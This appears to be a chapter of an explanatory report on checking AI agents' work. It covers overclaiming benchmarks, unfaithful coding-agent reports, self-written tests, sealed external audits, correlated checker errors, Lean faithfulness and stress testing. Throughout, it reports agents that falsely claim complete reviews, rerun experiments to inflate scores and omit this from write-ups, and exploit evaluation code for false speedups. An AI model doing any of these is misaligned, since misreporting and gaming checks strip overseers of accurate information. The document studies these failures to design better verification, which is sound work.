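Whether an agent did what its final report says it did is a simpler question than whether its work is correct. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench to answer the simpler question in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. The agents reviewed a folder of files in one of five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs, and had to state how they had scoped the review. Each model could take in all the files at once, so no agent had to skip any.

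The researchers measured reading from the transcript, which records every command and its output. A file counted as read if the output included at least one line found only in that file. This rule is generous, since a keyword search that returns one such line is enough. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models. They read every line in only 19.3% of runs.

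A judge model then compared the agent's report with the list of unread files. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. All of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports falsely claimed completeness, while Grok-4.6's usually left the gap out.

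Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files to see whether this mattered. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, against 32.4% for runs that had read something from every file. The agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their output, and 1.8% otherwise. They therefore missed defects mainly because they had skipped reading, and the false reports kept users from knowing this. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more of the defects, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

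Delegation didn't make the reports more honest. In another 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are extra copies of the model that each take part of the work. Requiring them led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues don't infer any intent to deceive. They suggest that training may reward reports that only look complete, because the grader can't tell them from complete ones, but they didn't test this. OpenAI had trained its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, which reduced its false claims. But the later GPT-5.6 models in this study were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

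The 67.9% figure shouldn't be applied to everyday work. The researchers made the folders large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

### Reports from ordinary programming work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about everyday use in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 work reports from real sessions whose developers had agreed to publish the logs. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what it could support.

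The researchers separately examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. This sample excludes errors that nobody noticed. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. The rest included wrong counts, results credited to the wrong version of the software, and causes stated as fact without evidence.

Not all of these cases are false reporting in OverclaimBench's narrow sense. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project and found this out only after the user complained, so this was mainly an undetected error. In another session, an agent said it had added a help tooltip in seven places, which its own edits contradicted. In one of those places, it had only imported the code for the tooltip and never displayed it.

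Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took less than 6 minutes.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model can catch unfaithful claims when it has both the report and the log. Without guidance, GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With guidance based on the known kinds of error, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Since the model caught more unfaithful claims and raised fewer false alarms, the guidance made it more accurate, whereas the bug-hunting instruction only made GPT-5.2-Codex more suspicious of everything. These scores may be somewhat too high because the researchers who designed the detector also labelled the claims.

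### Judging research

Research is harder to check than code because no test can settle whether an idea is new or important. An agent can also make a weak result look strong more easily in research than in code.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method for language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain once the researchers allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

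Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When progress stalled, both repeated nearly identical training runs until luck produced a higher score. This is the best-of-many-versions problem from the previous section, but here the agent selects the version. In its log, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both also overstated how original their methods were.

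More self-checking wouldn't have helped here, since both agents had written in their logs that the reruns would falsely inflate the scores. This information was missing from the report. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The experiment covered only one human method.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use per question. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

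The agents' reviewer, a separate copy that saw only the finished paper, didn't accept either paper in any round of revision. It also raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For example, one expert complained that the traits studied looked hand-picked, and the agents' reviewer had called them hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case". This fits the finding from the command line that the errors agents flag tend to be real.

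The reviewer's calibration was still off. It mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed fatal and minor flaws as if they mattered equally. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a new approach. An outside AI reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports.

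Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in either paper. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. In five cases a subagent invented or misdescribed a result, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check such work, caught all five. Those instructions may explain part of the contrast with Epoch AI's experiment. The contrast probably also arose because Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a numerical score, which reruns can inflate.

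The human graders weren't neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the agents' own reviewer had independently found many of the same faults, so bias can hardly explain the rejections.

The study can't establish whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), by contrast, AI reviewers judged five AI-written papers favourable or borderline for a workshop, but nobody compared those verdicts with human decisions. To measure a reviewer's judgement, researchers would have to give it both good and bad papers whose quality human experts had already assessed.

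## What must lie outside a system's control for a check to work?

An agent that repeatedly improves a program has to decide which changes to keep, and the easiest way is to let it write its own tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the agent can rewrite both the program and the tests in every round.

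The researchers used seven language models and five Atari video games. Each model wrote a program to play the game, along with a file of tests for that program. In each of ten rounds, the model saw the current code and its test results, then submitted new versions of both files. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests passed. The researchers measured the real game score separately, over 30 plays that the model never saw. In these hidden plays the game behaved slightly differently, for instance by sometimes repeating the program's last action instead of carrying out the new one.

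### High self-scores and low game scores

All 35 pairs of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the final programs scored below random play. GPT-5.5 ended with a self-score of 1.00 on every game, but its Seaquest program scored 0, compared with 68 for random play, and its Pong program lost by the maximum 21 points.

Six of the 15 programs were Pong players that scored −21, barely below the −20.7 of random play. The other nine failed more clearly. A self-score of 1.00 means only that a program passed the tests the agent had written, not that the agent expected it to win. The gap is therefore not overconfidence in the strict sense, which compares two numbers on the same scale. But the agent relied on the self-score to decide whether a change had helped, and it was nearly useless for that.

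Some agents never found a good program, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one run on Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball off a paddle, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its pass rate on its own tests stayed close to 1.00 throughout.

An agent can build the same mistake into a program and its tests without cheating or showing the preference for its own work that models sometimes have. If it wrongly assumes that the paddle always responds to commands, both the program and the tests will rely on that assumption. The program will pass the tests but fail when the game repeats an old action.

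Guo and colleagues tried two rules to make the agents' tests more trustworthy. One allowed only changes that made the tests stricter. The other required each new program to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of six models ended with worse Breakout programs than they had with no rule. An agent can make its tests stricter about situations that don't matter, and a program can beat a trivial one while being worse than the program it replaces.

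### A limit on what the system's own evidence can settle

There is a mathematical reason why better rules for reading the same evidence may not help. Suppose a gate decides whether each new version replaces the old one, using only evidence the agent can see. The gate can make two kinds of error. It rejects some versions that are no worse than the old one, at a rate α, and accepts some that are worse, at a rate β. Guo and colleagues show that

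α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the visible evidence separates good versions from bad ones. It is the largest difference, over everything the gate could observe, between the probability of that observation for a good version and for a bad one.

To prove the inequality, we can treat a gate as a list of observations that lead to acceptance. A good version produces an observation on the list with probability 1 − α, and a bad version does so with probability β. The difference, 1 − α − β, can't exceed TV, because TV is the largest such difference for any list. Rearranging gives the result.

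Suppose good versions pass all the agent's tests 95% of the time, bad versions pass them 75% of the time, and nothing else the agent can see separates them better. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, and at least one of them is 0.4 or higher. A gate that accepts all and only the versions that pass every test wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones and wrongly accepts 75% of the bad ones. A stricter gate can accept fewer bad versions only by rejecting more good ones.

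The limit depends on the evidence, and an agent's own evidence is sometimes excellent. When a compiler rejects a faulty line, TV for that kind of fault is close to 1 and the inequality constrains very little. The limit also applies to outside tests, since a hidden test run under the wrong conditions can have a low TV. Moving a test outside the agent's control therefore helps only if the new evidence better separates good versions from bad ones.

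### The sealed acceptance procedure

Guo and colleagues' remedy, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), lets the agent write tests but doesn't use them to decide what is accepted. "Exogenous" means that the deciding evidence comes from outside the agent.

1. The agent submits a candidate, consisting of a new program and new tests. The system rejects it at once if it fails basic validity checks.
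2. The system runs the agent's tests and records the self-score, for analysis only.
3. The system runs the current program and the candidate on a fixed set of hidden trials, called the audit. The averages are b for the current program and c for the candidate.
4. The system works out a tolerance, δ, which is either a fixed minimum or a set fraction of b, whichever is larger.
5. If c is at least b − δ, the candidate replaces the current program. If not, the system keeps both the old program and the old tests.
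6. The agent learns whether the system accepted the candidate, and nothing else.

In an invented example, the tolerance is 10%, with a minimum of 0.5 points, and the current program scores 12.0 on the audit. The tolerance is therefore 1.2 points, and a candidate needs at least 10.8. The agent submits a candidate with a perfect self-score and an audit score of 11.3. The system accepts it, although it did slightly worse than the current program, because a difference that small may be luck. The new bar is 11.3 minus 1.13, or about 10.2. The next candidate also has a perfect self-score but scores 7.5 on the audit, so the system rejects it and restores the 11.3-point program and its tests.

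The tolerance can let small losses accumulate, because each comparison is with the current program rather than the best one so far. With these invented settings, ten acceptances in a row, each exactly at the limit, would lower the score from 12 to about 4.

The researchers measured the outcome on hidden plays that were separate from the audit trials, so picking the best of many versions did not inflate the final figures.

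### What the sealed audit gained

The table gives the average final Breakout score for each model over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5. In the last column, the system used the same audit but also gave the agent its audit scores.

| Model | No protection | Sealed audit | Audit with scores revealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
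| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The sealed audit did better than no protection for every model. Revealing the scores lowered the result for five models and left one unchanged, probably because the agent can then adjust its program to raise its score on the hidden trials without seeing them. The size of this harm is uncertain because Doubao accounts for more than half of the total drop, and its three sealed runs were spread over about 52 points. Without Doubao, the average falls from 18.8 to 15.9.

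On three other games, with four models each, the sealed audit improved 9 of 12 results, tied in 2 and did slightly worse in 1. DeepSeek's Ms. Pac-Man program went from 204 points to 1,092. An audit can only preserve a good program that has already been found, and both ties were Pong programs that lost by the full 21 points with or without it.

These comparisons didn't give every condition the same number of attempts, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that did, with four models on Breakout only. One condition was a gate that used only the agent's own tests but restored the last accepted version after a rejection. The average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with the sealed audit. All three conditions had reached similar peaks, but the unprotected agents then lost 6.9 points, compared with 0.5 with the self-test gate and 0.4 with the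 audit.

About four fifths of the gain came without any outside test, from saving old versions and going back to them when the agent's own tests failed. The remaining 1.5 points could be chance with so few runs. In the larger experiment, the self-test gate did much worse than the audit (13.4 against 30.0 for Gemini, for example), but the number of attempts may have differed. The paper concludes that some external acceptance boundary is "necessary", but the equal-attempts result is too weak to support that.

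The audit can also pick the wrong program. In a longer DeepSeek run, the second accepted version raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, while its true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The system then correctly rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0, but the program it kept was the worse of the two it had accepted. More hidden trials would reduce errors due to chance, but they wouldn't help if the audit conditions differ from real use in a way that changes which program is better.

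### Outside tests have faults too

A test can be outside the agent's control and still be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild old software, found 28 defects in its own checking programs. One program gave full marks for passing at least 90% of cases. With 13 cases, passing 12 was enough, so a circuit design with a proven fault passed.

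In another case, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference answer. The reference included a scale factor that the specification did not mention, so the models may well have been right. The study now treats identical failures across several systems as a reason to check the test, though it notes that the systems may instead share an error.

An outside test also protects only what it measures. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tampered with the benchmark that a self-improving agent learned from. In response, the agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks, which confirm that a program is talking to the right website. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after more rounds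 on a clean benchmark. The agent didn't control the first benchmark, but an attacker did, and the clean one presumably didn't score security.

### Two checkers with the same blind spots

A common response to an imperfect check is to add a second one. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults. If each checker misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If their misses are correlated, the joint rate for two checkers with the same miss rate p is

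p² + r × p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. The pair misses 5.5% of faults, more than five times what independence would give. The second checker has cut the misses by less than half, instead of by nine tenths.

Checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never communicate, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose a fifth of all faults are hard, and each checker misses half of the hard ones and none of the others, so each misses 10% overall. Even if two checkers miss hard faults independently and at random, both will miss a quarter of the hard faults, or 5% of all faults.

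*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI that writes code and an AI that checks it. The share of flaws that get through is the product of the two error rates plus their covariance, which is the r × p(1 − p) term in the formula above. If both models learned from the same public code, they will probably both treat the same flaws as normal. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all of IEEE's conditions for independence, described in the first section, and still license the same model.

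A tester can measure how independent a checker is from the builder by planting flaws from an unrelated source among the builder's own and comparing how often the checker misses each kind. If it misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and a ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Nobody has yet measured whether AI builders, defenders and attackers all fail together, and Ghanem labels the claim that they do a hypothesis.

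### From student programmers to coding agents

Engineers once hoped to avoid the problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, who were not allowed to communicate, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program first had to pass 200 tests. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

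In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used the original specification with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of these made no errors on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

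Many of the failures came from deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. Programs written by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs, and voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. But over half of the single programs' failures came from one bad program that failed 10,469 times, and a majority vote easily overrules a lone failure. No group failed more than 419 times, and the groups that failed at all averaged about 416. Such similar counts suggest that in almost all of these groups, two of the three programs had made the same mistake, which voting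 could not remove.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, supports the same conclusion. It tested code from twelve models on 224 problems. Combining five versions by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when all the versions came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

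### Panels of AI judges

Language models also share errors when they answer questions or judge other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give a third. Unrelated test-takers would also agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The more worrying result is that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

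When one model marks another, it will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones. They also found that judges underrated stronger models because they couldn't recognise correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Nine models from seven families had an average error correlation of 0.391 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, no number of extra judges would raise the equivalent above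 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best member alone on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be debatable, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed.

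*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, found much the same. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between families. If the two checkers in the earlier example, which each miss 10%, had these correlations, they would both miss 5.8% and 4.1% of errors respectively. Using a second company's model therefore helps, but the joint miss rate stays well above the 1% that independence would give. Unlike Kohli's panel, the *SynthAVE* panel did beat each of its members.

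A bigger change is to use a check that works differently. Ghanem suggests formal proofs and tools that follow fixed rules, because they don't learn from the same data as the model. Running a program and timing it is another such check, as a public incident involving Sakana AI showed.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write CUDA kernels, the small programs that do AI arithmetic on Nvidia chips. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard AI toolkit, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

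Within days, outsiders had examined and run the programs. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown and that Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI employee, pointed to a subtle error in the code. Sakana then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it skip the check for correct results in some cases. The company apologised, and its chief executive, David Ha, put the real speedup closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

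Unlike Guo and colleagues' agents, Sakana's system didn't write the test. But the programs it wrote could interfere with the evaluation while it was running, and the system kept whichever programs scored best. A test therefore has to be protected from the system's output as well as from the system itself. Sakana's staff had no reason to fake a result that anyone could disprove in an afternoon, so they seem to have deceived themselves, using favourable evidence that a search procedure produced.

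The company's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), shows how much of the apparent gain came from flaws in the test. A later version of the system averaged a speedup of 3.13 times on 200 standard tasks. The average fell to 1.49 times after the researchers excluded tasks with known flaws, such as needlessly slow reference programs or outputs so small that rounding errors could hide mistakes. Some programs that exploited those flaws showed false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

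The new test runs each program with several kinds of input and starting conditions, instead of the old test's single configuration, and measures running time in more than one way. Language models still check the programs first for three kinds of error. On small sets of examples, they were right 73% to 82% of the time, which is far too low to certify a program but good enough to decide which ones are worth running on a real chip. Running those programs on the chip then shows which ones work and how fast they are.

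### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean is the closest thing to an incorruptible outside test. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and the checker confirms that each step follows from the rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how confident they were. An AI can't get a bad proof accepted by making more attempts.

However, Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the one somebody wanted to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a standard theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is closed and bounded, such as all numbers from 0 to 1.) A faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point, then states that the function's value at some point x is at least as high as at every other point. Another version omits that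 requirement, which makes it false, so Lean will not accept a proof of it. A third reverses the order and states that for every point y there is some point x where the value is at least as high as at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself. Lean will accept the one-line proof, and the file will look like a proof of the theorem.

Such errors can be common when an AI writes both the statement and the proof. In March 2026, Igor Rivin's *From 67% to 97%* reported a test of Aristotle, Harmonic's automated prover, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced a Lean-verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements matched the textbook problem.

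A strict checker can even encourage such errors. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' written proofs into Lean to find their mistakes. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match, and Lean rejected the faulty statement. The software kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it, and so corrected the mistake it was supposed to find.

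A formal proof can also rest on assumptions that a reader has to look for. In May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence used AI to translate a ChatGPT-written counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős into Lean. A mathematician quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* read the file and found that it proved the counterexample only on the assumption that a certain deep theorem of number theory is true. The result is real, and mathematicians already accept the theorem, but people had to read the statement to establish what Lean had verified.

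The remedy resembles the sealed audit. Mathematicians can write the formal statement and have others check it before the AI starts work, then compare it with the statement in the finished file. The AI can then search for a proof by any method, because it can no longer influence what counts as success. Reading one statement is also far less work than checking a proof that may run to thousands of lines.

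## How is a test designed to make a system fail?

Even a sealed test can be too easy, because a test meant to confirm that a system works usually samples the conditions in which its makers expect it to work. To try to refute that claim, testers concentrate their trials where failure is most likely, just as a developer can tell a model reviewer to look for bugs.

A test designed to make a system fail finds more failures per trial, but the share of trials that fail no longer matches the failure rate in ordinary use. The tester therefore has to decide what to use the failures for. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three goals: falsification looks for any failure, most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure that real conditions are most likely to produce, and failure probability estimation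 works out how often the system will fail. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), Corso compares the search to a video game in which the player wins by causing a crash. He says falsification alone isn't enough for a car in city traffic, because "you can always find some pathological situation" that ends in a crash.

### The J-turn test

The J-turn program came out of a loop in which language models proposed driving commands, ran them in a simulator and revised them after seeing the results. The loop tried to minimise

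L = α₁ × heading error + α₂ × collision + α₃ × jerk

Heading error is how far the car's final direction is from a 180-degree turn, collision is 1 if the car hit something and 0 if it didn't, and jerk measures how abruptly its acceleration changed. The α values set how much each term counts. *ManeuverGPT* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025) reports the 90.11% success rate for a sedan and a rate of 70.57% for a sports coupe.

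Chandra Shekar and colleagues judged each trial by a separate acceptance test, which also required the car to be under control at the end. For completion, the car had to turn between 170 and 190 degrees before the program handed back control. For recoverability, during the last half-second it had to rotate no faster than 20 degrees per second and travel within 15 degrees of the direction it was facing.

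Each of the 1,152 trials used a different combination of six conditions.

| Condition | Values tested |
| --- | --- |
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, fog, rain |
| Wait between placing the car and starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 seconds |
| Reverse speed at which the program starts to steer | 6, 10, 14, 18 metres per second |
| Heading change at which it starts to counter-steer | 75, 90, 105 degrees |
| Time of day | Day, night |
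| Time the simulation runs on after the turn | 0, 5, 10 seconds |

The last two shouldn't affect the turn, so they serve as a check on the test. They made almost no difference. The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%), and in 195 of those (16.9% of all trials) it was also under control at the end. It turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees, and too far in 271. The change from the development conditions therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop from 90%. The recoverability requirement, that the car also be under control at the end, accounts for less than 2 points.

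The 16.9% acceptance rate is an average over a partly artificial grid of conditions. Two of the six conditions are settings of the program itself. Half of the twelve combinations of these settings never worked, while the best worked 56.2% of the time. None of the 288 trials with a half-second wait succeeded, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension after the simulator had placed it on the road. Without those trials, the acceptance rate is 22.6%. Fog had by far the lowest rate, at 4.9%, but the car was already rolling at the start of the fog trials, so the effect of weather is unclear.

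The grid showed that the two settings interact. Later counter-steering helped at a reverse speed of 10 metres per second, but at 6 metres per second it prevented the car from completing the turn. A tester who varied one setting at a time could have missed this.

The choice of score also affected which settings looked best. The test software's built-in score accepted any turn between 155 and 205 degrees and kept measuring after the program had handed back control. By that score, the best combination was 18 metres per second with 105 degrees, at 54.2%, but that combination never passed the acceptance test. The car typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way.

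### Searching from the extremes

Each new condition multiplies the number of combinations to test, and running a thousand J-turns with a real car is impractical. Chandra Shekar and colleagues therefore designed a search that needs fewer trials. It relies on the idea that physical failures tend to occur at extremes, such as the highest speed or the shortest wait.

1. Test every combination of the lowest and highest values, in each kind of weather (128 trials).
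2. Where two tests that differ in only one condition disagree, test a value about halfway between them, and repeat until the boundary lies between neighbouring values (60 trials).
3. Test some combinations in the middle of the ranges, and bisect around those too (32 trials).
4. Test the untested neighbours of every success, until tested combinations surround all the successes (411 trials).

For example, if the turn works at a reverse speed of 6 metres per second and fails at 18, the search tries 10. If 10 works, it tries 14.

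The researchers replayed this search on their existing results. The search used 631 trials, 55% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 successes. The other 14 were in two small areas at high reverse speeds, where few trials succeeded.

Missing a few successes does little harm. But most systems that people want to release succeed far more often than they fail, so their small isolated areas would be failures, and the search could miss them for the same reason.

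Coverage measures are supposed to show a tester such gaps. The first measure in this study, based on the share of each condition's values that the search tried at least once, was 100%. The second, the share of the boundary between success and failure that the search found, was 92.8%. Only the second showed the gap, and the researchers could calculate it only because they had run the whole grid.

Corso and colleagues describe coverage measures that don't require knowing where the failures are. One is dispersion, the radius of the largest untested region. Suppose a tester rates the wetness of a road from 0 to 1 and runs tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The largest gap runs from 0.2 to 1, so the dispersion is half its width, or 0.4. Another measure, discrepancy, compares the share of tests in a region with the share of the space that region takes up. Here, three quarters of the tests are in the driest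 fifth of the range. Evenly spaced tests do well on both measures, and *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends them as a fallback when nobody knows where the failures are. But even full coverage of the listed conditions doesn't show how the system behaves in a condition that nobody listed.

### Checking the simulator against a real car

The researchers also recorded a real Mini Cooper making two J-turns in a parking lot. They chose a low reverse speed, about 6 metres per second, at which the simulation had predicted the turn could succeed.

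| Measure | Real run 1 | Real run 2 | Average of accepted simulated trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rotation speed | 40°/s | 128°/s | 150°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.6° | 1.9° | 0.25° |

The heading change and the angle at which the car slid both matched well. Rotation speed depends on the car's speed, so it can be compared only after allowing for the higher speeds in the simulation. In the last two rows, the simulated car had much higher sideways acceleration than the real one but leaned only about a tenth as much, although a real car leans more when the acceleration is higher. In simulated runs under the development conditions, the acceleration reached about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

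A tester can therefore trust this simulator more to predict whether the car will turn round than how close it will come to rolling over. Both real runs tested J-turns that the simulator predicted would succeed, which is sensible because a failed one can wreck the car. But these runs can't confirm that the predicted failures would happen on a real road.

### Adaptive stress testing

A grid of tests can cover six conditions that stay fixed during a trial, but not a disturbance that can change every second. For example, ten options at each of 50 steps give 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a second learner to find sequences that make the system fail.

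Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat this as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The state is everything about the simulation at that moment, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft. An action is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another pilot. The reward depends on the stage of the trial:

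- At each step before the end, the learner receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance x in state s.
- If the trial ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the trial ends without one, it loses d, the miss distance, which measures how close the system came to failing.

The miss distance guides the learner towards failure, because a narrow escape scores higher than an uneventful flight. The logarithms steer it towards likely failures, since adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. The learner loses 2 × 2.3 = 4.6 points for a crash that takes two disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1. It loses 6.9 points for a crash that takes one disturbance with a probability of 0.001, so the first crash, which is ten times as likely, scores higher. Without the logarithms, the learner could succeed every time by making an oncoming car swerve into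 the lane at the last moment.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. The researchers received ACAS X as a compiled program and couldn't see its internal state, so they let the learner choose the simulator's random seeds, the numbers that determine its chance events. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the learner could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that had led to it.

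The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, and a failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The learner found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time.

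The encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the learner had 2,000 attempts at each, so the 18% does not measure collision risk. In a set of nearly 6 million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision in about 0.017%, compared with 0.022% for TCAS.

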